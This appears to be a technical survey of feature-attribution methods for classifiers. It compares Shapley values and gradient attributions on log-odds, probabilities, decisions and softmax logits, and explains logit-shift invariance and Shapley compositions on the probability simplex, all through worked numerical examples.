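The term in front of the sum involves no features, and each term in the sum involves only one, so the model is feature-additive in log-odds. It is not feature-additive in log-probability, because the formula for log-probability still contains log P(x), which depends on all the features at once. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* gives this as a reason for comparing cases by their log-odds.

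Each term in the sum is a weight of evidence, a quantity that the statistician I. J. Good popularised. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) describes two equivalent ways to read it. It is the logarithm of the factor by which a finding multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. It is also the logarithm of how many times more likely the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a fever doubles the odds of flu, then fever is twice as common among people with flu as among people without it, and its weight of evidence is log 2.

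Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko used the same quantity in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008), which presented an early method for explaining single predictions. They compared a classifier's prediction with the prediction it would make when the value of one feature is unknown. They measured the change as a difference in probability, in log-probability (the information difference) or in log-odds (the weight of evidence). These are the three outputs compared in the previous section.

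Naive Bayes shows how differently the three behave. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, and that fever is four times as common among them as among the other patients, and cough three times as common. The odds of flu start at 1 to 9. A fever multiplies them by 4 and a cough by 3. If the doctor has not checked a symptom, the model leaves its factor out. The table shows the effect of learning that a patient has a fever, using natural logarithms.

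| Measure of the change | Before asking about a cough | After learning of a cough |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of probabilities | 0.208 | 0.321 |
| Information difference | 1.124 | 0.827 |
| Weight of evidence | 1.386 | 1.386 |

The cough makes the fever look more important on the probability scale and less important on the log-probability scale, but it doesn't change the fever's weight of evidence.

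If two features each suffice for a prediction, removing one feature at a time gives both an attribution of zero on any scale, because removing either one alone changes nothing. The Shapley value avoids this by also removing features together. Robnik-Šikonja's *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* gives an overview of both approaches, calling the one-feature method EXPLAIN and the Shapley-based method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko IME.

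For naive Bayes, with a reference distribution in the marginal form, a feature's Shapley value on log-odds is its weight of evidence minus the average weight of that feature in the reference population. If 80% of flu patients and 20% of other patients have a fever, a fever has a weight of 1.386 and its absence a weight of −1.386. Since 26% of all patients have a fever, the average weight is −0.665, and the Shapley value of a fever is about 2.05. This is larger than 1.386 because it compares the patient with an average patient, who probably has no fever, rather than with a patient whose temperature is unknown. The amount subtracted is the same for every patient, and *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* uses this to prove that two cases are exactly as far apart in their Shapley values as in their weights of evidence.

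Good also gave an axiomatic argument for the weight of evidence, which Alvarez-Melis and colleagues reproduce. He required a measure of evidence to depend only on how probable the evidence is under the hypothesis and under its negation, to determine the updated probability when combined with the prior, and to add up over separate pieces of evidence. Only the weight of evidence, up to a constant factor, meets these requirements. Bayes' rule combines pieces of evidence by multiplying likelihood ratios, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. But the theorem assumes additivity, so it can't show that a measure of evidence ought to be additive.

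### When the evidence does not add up

Naive Bayes is additive because it assumes that features are independent given the class, which may be false. Suppose a clinic records fever twice, once from the nurse and once from the doctor, and the two entries always agree. Naive Bayes multiplies the odds of flu by 4 for each entry and gives a probability of 0.64 when it should be 0.31. The attributions describe this model correctly, but they count the same evidence twice.

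Without the assumption, a feature's contribution has to be measured relative to what is already known. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* defines a feature's conditional weight of evidence as the change in log-odds from learning it last, after all the others. If applicants with a given record have a 10% risk of default, and adding their credit-card balance raises this to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25 and the balance has a conditional weight of 0.81. These conditional weights need not sum to the total. Each of two identical fever entries has a conditional weight of zero, because the other already contains its information. If instead the class probability depends only on whether two fair coins match, neither coin is informative alone, so each gets the full weight when it comes last, and the sum is twice the total.

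Revealing the features one at a time makes the weights add up to the total again. The first fever entry gets log 4 and the repeated entry gets nothing. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues base their method on these sequential conditional weights. If the classifier does not provide the distribution of the features within each predicted class, they fit a separate model of it. Each feature's weight, however, depends on the order in which the features are revealed. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* averages over all orders, which gives each fever entry half of log 4. If the model's probabilities are the true ones and the averaging is conditional, this average is the Shapley value of the hybrid output from the previous section, which averages probabilities and then converts to log-odds.

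### Logistic regression and the probit model

Logistic regression directly assumes that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ. It does not estimate how common each feature value is within a class, so its terms need not be weights of evidence. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that βᵢxᵢ can be read as a weight of evidence only if the features are also assumed to be independent, as in naive Bayes. When the fever entry is duplicated, logistic regression can split the effect of fever between the two coefficients instead of counting it twice.

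The Shapley value on log-odds is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's average. Kumar and Chandran note that this formula holds regardless of how the features are distributed. If the features are dependent, however, it requires the marginal form of the Shapley value, because the conditional form can assign a nonzero value to a feature whose coefficient is zero.

The probit model replaces the sigmoid with Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and gives the probability as Φ(η), where η is again a weighted sum of the features. The two curves have similar shapes, but a probit model is feature-additive in η and not in log-odds. Raising η from 0 to 1 adds 1.67 to the log-odds, and raising it from 1 to 2 adds 2.09. How much a feature that contributes 1 to η changes the log-odds therefore depends on the other features, so log-odds are not the additive scale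 for every classifier.

If at least two features vary continuously, a model can be feature-additive on only one scale, apart from changes of unit and zero point. Suppose that both η and some smooth function h(η) are sums of one-feature terms. If changing one feature adds b to η, the resulting change in h can't depend on the other features, so it is the same for every starting value of η. Since this holds for every b, the graph of h must be a straight line.

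### Closed forms on three outputs

Kumar and Chandran work out how the Shapley values of such models change with the output. They take two independent, normally distributed features, rescaled so that both have mean 0 and coefficient 1, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The score is η = β₀ + x₁ + x₂, which is the log-odds in the logistic model. The Shapley values for the score are x₁ and x₂.

For the probability, one needs the average of Φ(η) when some features are unknown. In that case η is normally distributed. Its mean m is β₀ plus the known features, and its variance s² is the sum of the variances of the unknown ones. The average follows from a trick. Φ(η) is the probability that an independent standard normal variable ε is at most η. Its average is therefore the probability that ε − η is at most 0. The difference ε − η is itself normal, with mean −m and variance 1 + s², so

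average of Φ(η) = Φ( m / √(1 + s²) ).

Unknown features thus pull the average towards 0.5, and the more they vary, the stronger the pull.

The logistic model has no such formula, so Kumar and Chandran replace σ(η) with Φ(η/√λ), where λ = 8/π ≈ 2.55. The two curves have the same slope at zero and never differ by more than about 0.02. The 1 under the square root then becomes λ. Having many features is another reason to approximate. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, prove that for independent features, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output, and that both can be intractable for logistic regression. The average log-odds is easy to compute because the log-odds are a sum of terms that can be averaged separately.

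Inserting these averages into the Shapley formula for two features gives

φ₁ = ½ [ Φ( (β₀ + x₁)/√(λ + σ₂²) ) − Φ( β₀/√(λ + σ₁² + σ₂²) ) ] + ½ [ Φ( (β₀ + x₁ + x₂)/√λ ) − Φ( (β₀ + x₂)/√(λ + σ₁²) ) ],

with λ = 1 for the probit model. The upper bracket is the effect of learning x₁ first, and the lower one is the effect of learning it second. Both features and both variances appear, although on the score φ₁ was just x₁.

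Kumar and Chandran treat the yes-or-no decision as a third output, equal to 1 if η is at least 0. Its formula is the same with λ = 0, except that the term in which both features are known is exactly 0 or 1. The following values are for a probit model with β₀ = 0, σ₁ = 2 and σ₂ = 1, at the input x₁ = x₂ = 1.

| Explained output | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score η | 1 | 1 | 2 |
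| Probability | 0.282 | 0.195 | 0.477 |
| Decision | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.500 |

The features contribute equally to the score, but the more variable one gets a larger attribution for the probability and the decision. Knowing that x₁ = 1 nearly determines the decision, since x₂ rarely varies enough to overturn it, while knowing only that x₂ = 1 leaves the decision much less certain. The attribution of x₁ also depends on the value of x₂. If x₂ rises to 3, the probability attribution of x₁ falls from 0.282 to 0.175, though neither x₁ nor its contribution to the score has changed.

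Attributions of the decision change abruptly at the threshold. Take two loan applicants with x₁ = 1, the first with x₂ just above −1 and the second just below. The bank accepts the first, with attributions of 0.516 to x₁ and −0.016 to x₂, and rejects the second, with attributions of 0.016 and −0.516. So the acceptance is attributed almost entirely to x₁ and the rejection almost entirely to x₂, even though the applicants are practically identical. Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the decision if the model is used to accept or reject applications. This explains the output that is actually used, but the attributions are least stable for borderline applicants, who have good reason to ask for an explanation.

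To see how often attributions on different outputs disagree, they simulated a million cases for each of several settings of the logistic model. With standard deviations of 2 and 1 and an average log-odds of 1, attributions on log-odds and on probability had different signs in 10.7% of cases, and the most important feature differed in 5.5%. With an average of 0, the figures were 6.5% and 3.5%. The disagreement almost vanished with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01, because the sigmoid is nearly straight over such a small range of log-odds. With standard deviations of 200 and 100, nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, and attributions on probability almost always agreed with those on the decision instead.

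The difference remains after averaging over many cases. When one feature varied 5 times as much as the other, its average absolute attribution was 5 times as large on log-odds and 6.4 times as large on probability. A ranking of features for the whole model therefore also depends on which output is explained.

### The argument for explaining logits

Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, argue for explaining logits instead of probabilities. They study a variant of the Shapley value that counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a root cause gets the credit it shares with its consequences. A nonlinear output can prevent this. For example, two independent, standard normal features play identical roles in the output (2x₁ + 2x₂)². But if x₁ always comes first, x₂ gets three times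 as much credit, measured by the variance each accounts for, because the product term 8x₁x₂ contributes nothing until both features are known, and then all of it goes to the later one.

Converting logits into probabilities is also nonlinear, so Kelen and colleagues expect similar problems when explaining probabilities. They write that probabilities are "inherently non-additive" except for mutually exclusive events. They regard this as a limitation that classification itself imposes on any additive explanation method, and call explaining the logits the natural solution where possible.

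The argument is sound for naive Bayes and logistic regression. Every interaction between fever and cough in the table above comes from the probability scale, and explaining log-odds removes it. But the argument does not hold for all classifiers, because the scale on which a model is additive depends on the model's design. For example, a random forest in which each tree uses a single feature averages the trees' probabilities, so it is feature-additive in probability but not in log-odds.

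Logits can contain interactions of their own. Kelen and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when it has to be feature-additive, using regression, which involves no sigmoid. On air-pollution data from five Chinese cities, the feature-additive model left 83% of the variance unexplained, compared with 63% for an unrestricted model. On superconductor data, the figures were 18% and 10%. A neural network that is free to use such interactions will have them in its logits too, so explaining the logits does not remove them.

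*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* argues that redundant evidence violates the additivity assumption of methods that work with probabilities and compresses their attributions. This is a fair objection to methods that approximate the model by a sum, but the Shapley value does not assume that the model is a sum. LIME is one of the methods that do approximate it this way, fitting a simple model to a classifier's outputs near one input. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues note that if LIME fits log-odds, it can recover a logistic regression's coefficients exactly, given enough samples and no penalty on coefficient size. A straight-line fit to the probabilities would only approximate the logistic curve.

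The main argument against explaining logits is that people act on probabilities. Suppose a bank lends 10,000 euros and loses all of it if the borrower defaults. A feature that adds 2 to the log-odds of default raises the expected loss by about 3,800 euros if the risk was 50%, but only by about 160 euros if it was 0.25%. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but the bank's reserves depend on the expected loss. Kumar and Chandran therefore recommend explaining the probability for models that estimate default rates.

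Log-odds are also hard to read. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested their weight-of-evidence tool on ten machine-learning practitioners. On a scale from 0 to 7, the participants rated their familiarity with log-odds ratios at 3.2 on average and with the weight of evidence at 0.9. After a roughly 40-minute tutorial, they answered questions about a model that sorts news articles into six categories. Most managed to use the tool, but two gave wrong answers because they confused negative evidence with negative feature values. Seven of the ten struggled with prior class probabilities, the term in front of the sum in naive Bayes.

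The same paper cites psychological research to support using log-odds, including findings that people express confidence in proportion to log-odds and are less biased when they answer on that scale. These findings don't show that people understand a bar chart of log-odds. The user study had no group that saw probability attributions, so it can't show which scale people read better. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues advise checking that the intended users understand log-odds before giving them these explanations.

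### An order that a change of scale preserves

The choice between log-odds and probability matters less for ranking features if the log-odds are feature-additive and the baseline is fixed. In that case, if one feature has a higher Shapley value than another on the log-odds, it also has a higher value on any output that increases with the log-odds.

To prove this, let cᵢ be the change in log-odds when feature i moves from its baseline value to its input value. This is the feature's Shapley value on log-odds. Let the explained output be h(z), where h is strictly increasing, and compare features i and j. For any set S that contains neither, the formula for φᵢ has one term in which i arrives after S and another in which it arrives after S and j. The formula for φⱼ has the matching terms with i and j exchanged. On subtraction, v(S) and v(S ∪ {i, j}) cancel, which leaves

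φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ),

where the sum runs over all sets S without i and j. The weights are positive. If z_S is the log-odds with only the features in S at their input values, each difference equals h(z_S + cᵢ) − h(z_S + cⱼ). Since h is increasing, this is positive for every S if cᵢ > cⱼ, and zero for every S if they are equal. So φᵢ − φⱼ has the same sign as cᵢ − cⱼ.

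The proof works for any scale on which the model is feature-additive, including the probit score. A weaker result holds for the yes-or-no decision, which never falls as the score rises but can stay the same. Two features may therefore tie, but they cannot reverse their order.

A similar argument shows that each attribution keeps its sign, because adding feature i changes the output in the direction of cᵢ whichever features came before. Features that raise the output therefore keep their order of size among themselves, and so do features that lower it. Two features can swap places in order of size only if one raises the output and the other lowers it, as with x₁ and x₂ in the three-feature example. Their signed order did not change, because one attribution stayed positive and the other stayed negative.

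Such a swap needs at least three features. With two features, the attributions sum to the total change in the output, which has the same sign as c₁ + c₂, so the feature with the larger effect on log-odds keeps the larger attribution. A third feature can move the output to a flat part of the curve in some orders and not in others, which changes how much each comparison contributes to the attributions.

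If the features interact in the log-odds, the proof fails for three or more features. The differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) can then be positive for some sets S and negative for others, so a change of scale can reverse the order of the attributions to i and j.

The result can fail even for a feature-additive model when attributions are averaged over a reference distribution. In the probit example with standard deviations of 2 and 1, let x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.2. The second feature has the higher attribution on the score, but on probability the first gets 0.271 and the second 0.215. According to Kumar and Chandran's formulas, x₂ would have to be about 1.58 times x₁ for the two attributions to be equal on probability.

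In the marginal form, a Shapley value is the average of the values computed against each reference case as a fixed baseline. The change of scale preserves the order of two features against each case, but it can reverse their order in the average if each feature leads against some cases, because it alters how much each case counts. This is why features A and B change places in the SHAP notebook described earlier, where B has a huge effect against only a few reference cases. If one feature contributes more to the log-odds than the other against every reference case, their order is also preserved in the average.

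## More than two classes: shifted logits and the geometry of probabilities

With two classes, the probability determines the log-odds. With three or more, "the logit" usually means the raw score of a single class, which the probabilities do not determine. Two networks can output the same probabilities for every input and still have different logits, so attributions of those logits can differ too.

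### One function added to every logit

Adding the same number g to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g), so the probabilities stay the same. This holds for each input separately, so g can be any function of the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding g changes the gradient of every logit by the gradient of g, which can be anything, but leaves the training loss and its gradient the same. They conclude that a logit is meaningless on its own.

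Suppose the classifier of cats, dogs and foxes uses two yes-or-no features, with logits

z_cat = 2x₁, z_dog = x₂, z_fox = 0.

For the input (1, 1) the logits are 2, 1 and 0, as for the photograph in the earlier example, and for the baseline (0, 0) they are all 0. The cat logit rises by 2, and all of this is attributed to x₁. If we add 5x₂ to all three logits, the cat logit becomes 2x₁ + 5x₂. The attributions are then 2 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, which makes x₂ look like stronger evidence for a cat. If we instead subtract 2x₁ from all three original logits, the cat logit is 0 for every input, and both attributions are 0. All three classifiers give identical probabilities, and the probability of "cat" rises from 0.33 to 0.67.

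One can produce any attributions this way, provided that every feature's value in the input differs from its baseline value. By linearity, the attributions of z + g are the attributions of z plus those of g. If g is a sum of one-feature functions, its attribution to a feature is the change in that feature's own term between baseline and input. One can therefore choose each term so that this change equals the desired attribution minus z's attribution to that feature. This holds for both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline.

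A constant g cancels out in these two methods, but it affects layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the logit back through the network so that the attributions add up to the logit's value. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that the language model GPT-2 gives its target word a raw logit of around −100. Attributions that add up to −100 mostly explain an arbitrary offset, so the paper first subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary.

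Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged only for scores that go straight into the softmax. Some language models first pass their logits through a tanh function to keep them within a range. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) explains that adding a constant before this step changes the resulting scores by unequal amounts, which alters the predictions. Adding a constant after this step still leaves the probabilities unchanged.

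### Which networks count as the same

Whether Integrated Gradients satisfies implementation invariance depends on what counts as the same model. If two models are the same only when they compute the same cat logit, attributions of that logit satisfy the axiom. The three classifiers above have different cat logits, so the axiom allows them different attributions. If models are the same whenever they compute the same probabilities, attributions of the logit violate the axiom. For this reason, Lerma and Lucas (2023) argue in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that Integrated Gradients has to use the softmax outputs. That is stricter than necessary, since attributions of some combinations of logits also satisfy the axiom, as shown below.

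The dummy axiom has the same problem. In the original classifier, x₂ never affects the cat logit, so it correctly gets zero attribution for that logit. But x₂ raises the dog logit and so lowers the probability of "cat". An auditor who explains only one of the three logits can therefore miss a feature that the predictions depend on. With two classes, explaining the log-odds avoids this problem, because a feature that never affects the log-odds never affects the probability either.

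In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered VGG19, an image classifier, to show the effect on heatmaps. They summed the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Then they ran Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight the regions of an image that matter for a class. For images of a football, a maze and a dog, the heatmaps computed from logits moved to the top-left corner, while the predictions and the heatmaps computed from probabilities did not change. Because the examples are few and the alteration is deliberate, the experiment shows only that heatmaps can change while predictions do not.

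Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, give a similar example with two final layers on the same frozen network. The second layer adds the same vector to the weights of every class, so the two make identical predictions. On a grid of images from different classes, LRP put 65.7% of its positive attribution on the right image with one layer and 11.9% with the other. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes the same mechanism for class activation maps, a family of heatmaps that includes Grad-CAM. If the weights for one internal feature rise equally for all classes, the heatmap gets brighter wherever that feature is active.

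Plain gradient descent on the usual log-loss never changes the sum of the class weights in a final linear layer, and so never changes their common part, because the derivatives with respect to the logits (pₖ − 1 for the correct class and pₖ for the others) sum to zero. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, gradually removes this common part. That would explain why many logit heatmaps look sensible, but the common part of the logits can be large in practice, as it is in GPT-2.

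Srinivas and Fleuret offer another explanation. They read exp(zₖ) as proportional to the joint probability of the input and class k, so the logits also describe which inputs are typical. Adding g changes how typical each input is but not the class probabilities given the input. A logit heatmap may therefore look sensible because the network has learned what typical cats look like, which doesn't explain why it chose "cat" over "dog". In their experiments, training that brought the implied distribution of inputs closer to the real data made the gradients more structured.

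Gairola and colleagues remove this freedom by training with binary cross-entropy, which gives each class its own sigmoid. Each logit is then the log-odds that its class is present, so shifting it changes that class's probability. However, the probabilities no longer have to sum to 1, so the method is better suited to images that can contain several classes than to choosing between mutually exclusive ones.

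### What a shift cannot change

A shift does not change the probabilities or anything computed from them, including the log-probability and the log-odds. It also does not change differences between logits, since zₖ − zⱼ = log(pₖ/pⱼ). A logit minus the average of all the logits stays the same too, because g cancels, and this difference equals log pₖ minus the average log-probability. The table gives Shapley values for the original classifier, with the shifted logits for comparison.

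| Explained output | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cat logit after adding 5x₂ to all | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Cat logit after subtracting 2x₁ from all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of cat | 0.453 | −0.122 | 0.332 |
| Log-probability of cat | 1.001 | −0.310 | 0.691 |
| Log-odds of cat against the rest | 2 | −0.620 | 1.380 |
| Cat logit minus the average logit | 1.333 | −0.333 | 1 |
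| Cat logit minus dog logit | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Cat logit minus fox logit | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Each of the last six rows is the same for all three classifiers. The rows differ from one another because they measure different things. For instance, x₂ does not help to tell a cat from a fox, so it gets zero in the last row, but it counts against "cat" when "dog" is among the alternatives.

In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) use differences between classes' heatmaps to train image classifiers that rely less on the background. The values in each heatmap sum to the logit of its class, and they prove that adding the same matrix to every class's heatmap leaves the probabilities unchanged. Penalising background attributions in these maps would be unreliable, because such a shift can change the explanation without changing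 any prediction. They therefore apply the penalty to the difference between two classes' maps, where the added matrix cancels. The differences between one class and all the others determine its probability, so this loses no information about the predictions.

An output that is unaffected by shifts in the logits can still mislead a reader. In *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018) study classifiers in which each class's logit is a sum of one curve per feature. They plot six models with three classes and one feature. All six make identical predictions, although the curves all rise in one model, all fall in another and oscillate in a third. A common remedy is to plot each logit minus that of a base class. They tried this on data about all births in the United States in 2011, with "alive" as the base class and eleven other classes for causes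 of death. Every curve fell as birthweight rose to 3,000 grams, and a medical expert who examined the plots found them misleading. The predicted probability of dying in an accident was lower for the smallest babies. If the probability of survival falls faster than the probability of accidental death, the ratio of accidental deaths to survivors rises even though accidental deaths become less likely.

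Subtracting the average has a similar weakness. Suppose the probabilities are 9% for cat, 90% for dog and 1% for fox, and a feature changes the three logits by 1, 2 and −3. The average change is zero, so the cat logit minus the average rises by 1. But the probability of "cat" falls to about 3.5%, because the dog logit rises faster. Zhang and colleagues instead require each curve to rise wherever the log-probability of its class rises on average, and to fall wherever it falls. Their method subtracts the average change in the logits unless this would make a curve move in the wrong direction, in which case it adjusts the shift just enough to correct it. Such a shift always exists, because ranking the classes by change in logit gives the same order as ranking them by change in log-probability.

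### How the softmax gradient brings in the other classes

Explaining a probability also subtracts the other classes, with weights that depend on the prediction. The derivative of the probability of class c is p_c(1 − p_c) with respect to its own logit and −p_c pₛ with respect to the logit of another class s. For the photograph, with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the three derivatives of the cat probability are 0.223, −0.163 and −0.060. They sum to zero, so raising all the logits equally does not change the probability. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, start LRP from these derivatives instead of from the logit. This subtracts more for likely alternatives than for unlikely ones, whereas an earlier method subtracted all the other classes equally.

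For a feature x, the chain rule gives

∂p_c/∂x = p_c(1 − p_c) × ( ∂z_c/∂x − Σ αₛ ∂zₛ/∂x ), with αₛ = pₛ/(1 − p_c),

where the sum runs over the other classes. The weights αₛ are the probabilities that the other classes would have if class c were impossible. In the example they are 0.73 for dog and 0.27 for fox. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, call the bracket a weighted contrast, following the paper whose results they reproduce. For most gradient-based methods, explaining the probability means explaining this contrast, up to a common factor.

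The bracket is also the derivative of the log-odds of class c, because these log-odds are z_c minus the log of the sum of exp(zₛ) over the other classes. The factor p_c(1 − p_c) therefore converts small changes in log-odds into changes in probability, just as it does with two classes.

This factor shrinks as the model becomes confident. If the cat logit were 10 instead of 2, the factor would fall from 0.223 to 0.00017. The weights for dog and fox would stay at 0.73 and 0.27, since they depend only on those two logits. For a single input, the factor is the same for every feature, so it changes the size of the gradients but not their proportions. The factor matters when comparing several inputs, when a method adds up gradients along a path, or when the numbers become too small for the computer to represent accurately.

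Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for path methods such as Integrated Gradients. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a method for language models, stops at the logit partly because the gradient through the softmax vanishes for very confident predictions. As a result, it misses suppressive components. In principle, the log-odds would avoid both problems, because their gradient includes the other classes but not the factor that makes the softmax gradient vanish.

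A gradient describes only the effect of small changes in the logits, but *DeltaTrace* (2026) gives an exact formula for large ones. Let ℓᵢ be the change in the probability of class i divided by the change in its log-probability. This ratio is the logarithmic mean of the old and new probabilities. The log-probability changes by Δzᵢ − Δa, where Δzᵢ is the change in the class's logit and a is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so the probability changes by ℓᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δa). These changes in probability sum to zero over all classes, so Δa is the average of the logit changes, weighted by the ℓᵢ.

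From the baseline to the photograph, the weights are 0.504 for cat, 0.301 for dog and 0.195 for fox. The logits change by 2, 1 and 0, so Δa is 1.309, and the log-probability of "cat" rises by 2 − 1.309 = 0.691, which matches the table. Applying the same weights to each feature gives 0.992 for x₁ and −0.301 for x₂, close to the Shapley values of 1.001 and −0.310. With two classes, the corresponding formula for the probability reduces to the factor Δp/Δz that DeepLIFT uses at a sigmoid.

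### The whole distribution as the output

So far, each explanation has covered one number. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) explain all the class probabilities at once in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*. They object that when each class is explained separately, adding the attributions to the baseline one at a time can give values outside the simplex, the set of all lists of positive numbers that sum to 1. For example, the three-feature model from the two-class section has a baseline probability of 0.731. Adding the attributions of x₁ (0.162) and x₃ (0.279) first gives a "probability" of 1.17, before the negative attribution of x₂ brings it back down.

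Their solution uses different arithmetic, which the statistician John Aitchison developed for data such as the proportions of minerals in a rock. Adding two distributions means multiplying them class by class and dividing by the total, so that the result sums to 1. Noé and colleagues write this operation as ⊕. For example, adding the proportions 4:1:1 and 1:4:1 gives 4:4:1. Equal probabilities act as zero, because multiplying every class by the same number leaves the proportions unchanged. Subtraction, written ⊖, divides class by class. Bayes' rule adds the prior and the likelihoods in this way.

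Multiplying a distribution by a number α means raising every probability to the power α and renormalising. For example, α = 1/2 turns probabilities in the ratio 16:4:1 into 4:2:1. Temperature scaling is the same operation with α = 1/T.

Logarithms turn this arithmetic into the ordinary kind. For three classes, Noé and colleagues use the coordinates

u = (1/√2) log(p₁/p₂) and w = √(2/3) log(√(p₁p₂)/p₃).

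The first coordinate compares class 1 with class 2, and the second compares both with class 3. Two coordinates are enough because the three probabilities sum to 1. In these coordinates, ⊕ is vector addition and powering is scalar multiplication. With these constants, distances do not depend on which classes are compared first.

The rest follows the usual Shapley calculation. The value function v(S) averages the coordinates over the unknown features, converts the result back into a distribution, and subtracts the base with ⊖. A feature's Shapley composition is the average change in v when the feature is added, taken over all orders and computed with ⊕ and powering. Like a prediction, it is a list of positive numbers that sum to 1, but it describes a change.

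A case small enough to work by hand uses two features and a fixed baseline, so there is nothing to average within v.

| Features set to 1 | Cat : dog : fox | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| x₁ | 4 : 1 : 1 | 0.667, 0.167, 0.167 |
| x₂ | 1 : 4 : 1 | 0.167, 0.667, 0.167 |
| Both | 9 : 4 : 1 | 0.643, 0.286, 0.071 |

When x₁ comes first, it multiplies the proportions by 4:1:1. When it comes second, it changes them from 1:4:1 to 9:4:1, multiplying them by 9:1:1. The geometric mean of these two changes, taken class by class, is 6:1:1. For x₂, the changes are 1:4:1 and 2.25:4:1, and their geometric mean is 1.5:4:1. Normalised to sum to 1, the Shapley compositions are (0.750, 0.125, 0.125) for x₁ and (0.231, 0.615, 0.154) for x₂. Multiplying 6:1:1 by 1.5:4:1 gives the prediction, 9:4:1, as completeness requires.

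In coordinates, x₁ is (1.27, 0.73) and x₂ is (−0.69, 0.73). The first feature favours cat over dog, the second favours dog over cat, and both count equally against fox. Noé and colleagues use the length of such a vector as the overall strength of a feature, which here is 1.46 for x₁ and 1.01 for x₂. Shapley values computed for the cat probability alone are 0.405 and −0.095, which don't show that x₂ favours cat over fox.

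In their iris example, they explain why a classifier labelled one flower versicolor. Petal width and petal length had the longest vectors, 1.27 and 1.02, while the two sepal measurements had lengths of 0.36 and 0.28. The vector for petal length was almost perpendicular to the direction that favours virginica over the other two species, and they conclude that petal length does not contribute to the probability of virginica. But a perpendicular vector only means that the ratio of virginica's probability to the geometric mean of all three stays the same. The probability itself can still change. For example, if a feature multiplies three equal probabilities by 4, ¼ and 1 before they are rescaled to sum to 1, its vector is perpendicular to the direction of the third class, but the probability of that class falls from 33% to 19%.

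### What the theorem covers

Noé and colleagues prove that the Shapley composition is the only attribution on the simplex that satisfies linearity, symmetry, completeness and the dummy axiom. Their theorem does not list the dummy axiom, but their proof uses it and the result needs it. Dividing the total change equally among all features satisfies the other three axioms, even if some features have no effect.

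Linearity here is defined with respect to ⊕ and powering, so it covers ensembles that multiply probabilities and renormalise, which is the same as adding logits. If two classifiers contribute equally to such an ensemble, a feature's composition for the ensemble is the renormalised geometric mean of its two compositions. The theorem does not guarantee a similar result for arithmetic averages of probabilities, as in random forests.

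The base is also a renormalised geometric mean, so someone who expects it to be the average prediction will misread it. Suppose two reference cases have probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The second class has a probability of 10% in both cases but 15% in the base, because renormalising the geometric means 0.28, 0.10 and 0.28 raises all three.

As with log-odds, no probability may be exactly zero, which can exclude random forests. Very small probabilities are allowed, but they can dominate the result. If a feature lowers the third class's probability from one in a million to one in a billion and leaves the ratio of the other two unchanged, its vector has a length of 5.6, nearly four times that of x₁ in the worked case, even though the change is irrelevant for most purposes. Noé and colleagues define the value function with conditional averages, but their estimation algorithm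 assumes that the features are independent.

### Component by component

Another theorem seems to rule out a joint explanation of several outputs. In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) extend completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity to any model that outputs a list of numbers, using ordinary addition of lists. They prove that the only attribution satisfying all four axioms consists of separate Shapley values for each output. A method that lets one output influence the attributions of another must therefore violate at least one axiom.

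The axioms prevent a rule from moving credit from one output to another. To prove this, choose a set T of features and one output k, and let v(S) be one unit of output k if S contains all of T, and zero otherwise. Features outside T never change v, so by the dummy axiom they get zero in every output. The features in T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they all get the same list of attributions. By completeness, these lists sum to one unit of output k and zero of every other output, so each feature in T gets an equal share of output k and nothing else. Every value function is a weighted sum of functions of this kind, so linearity extends the result to all value functions.

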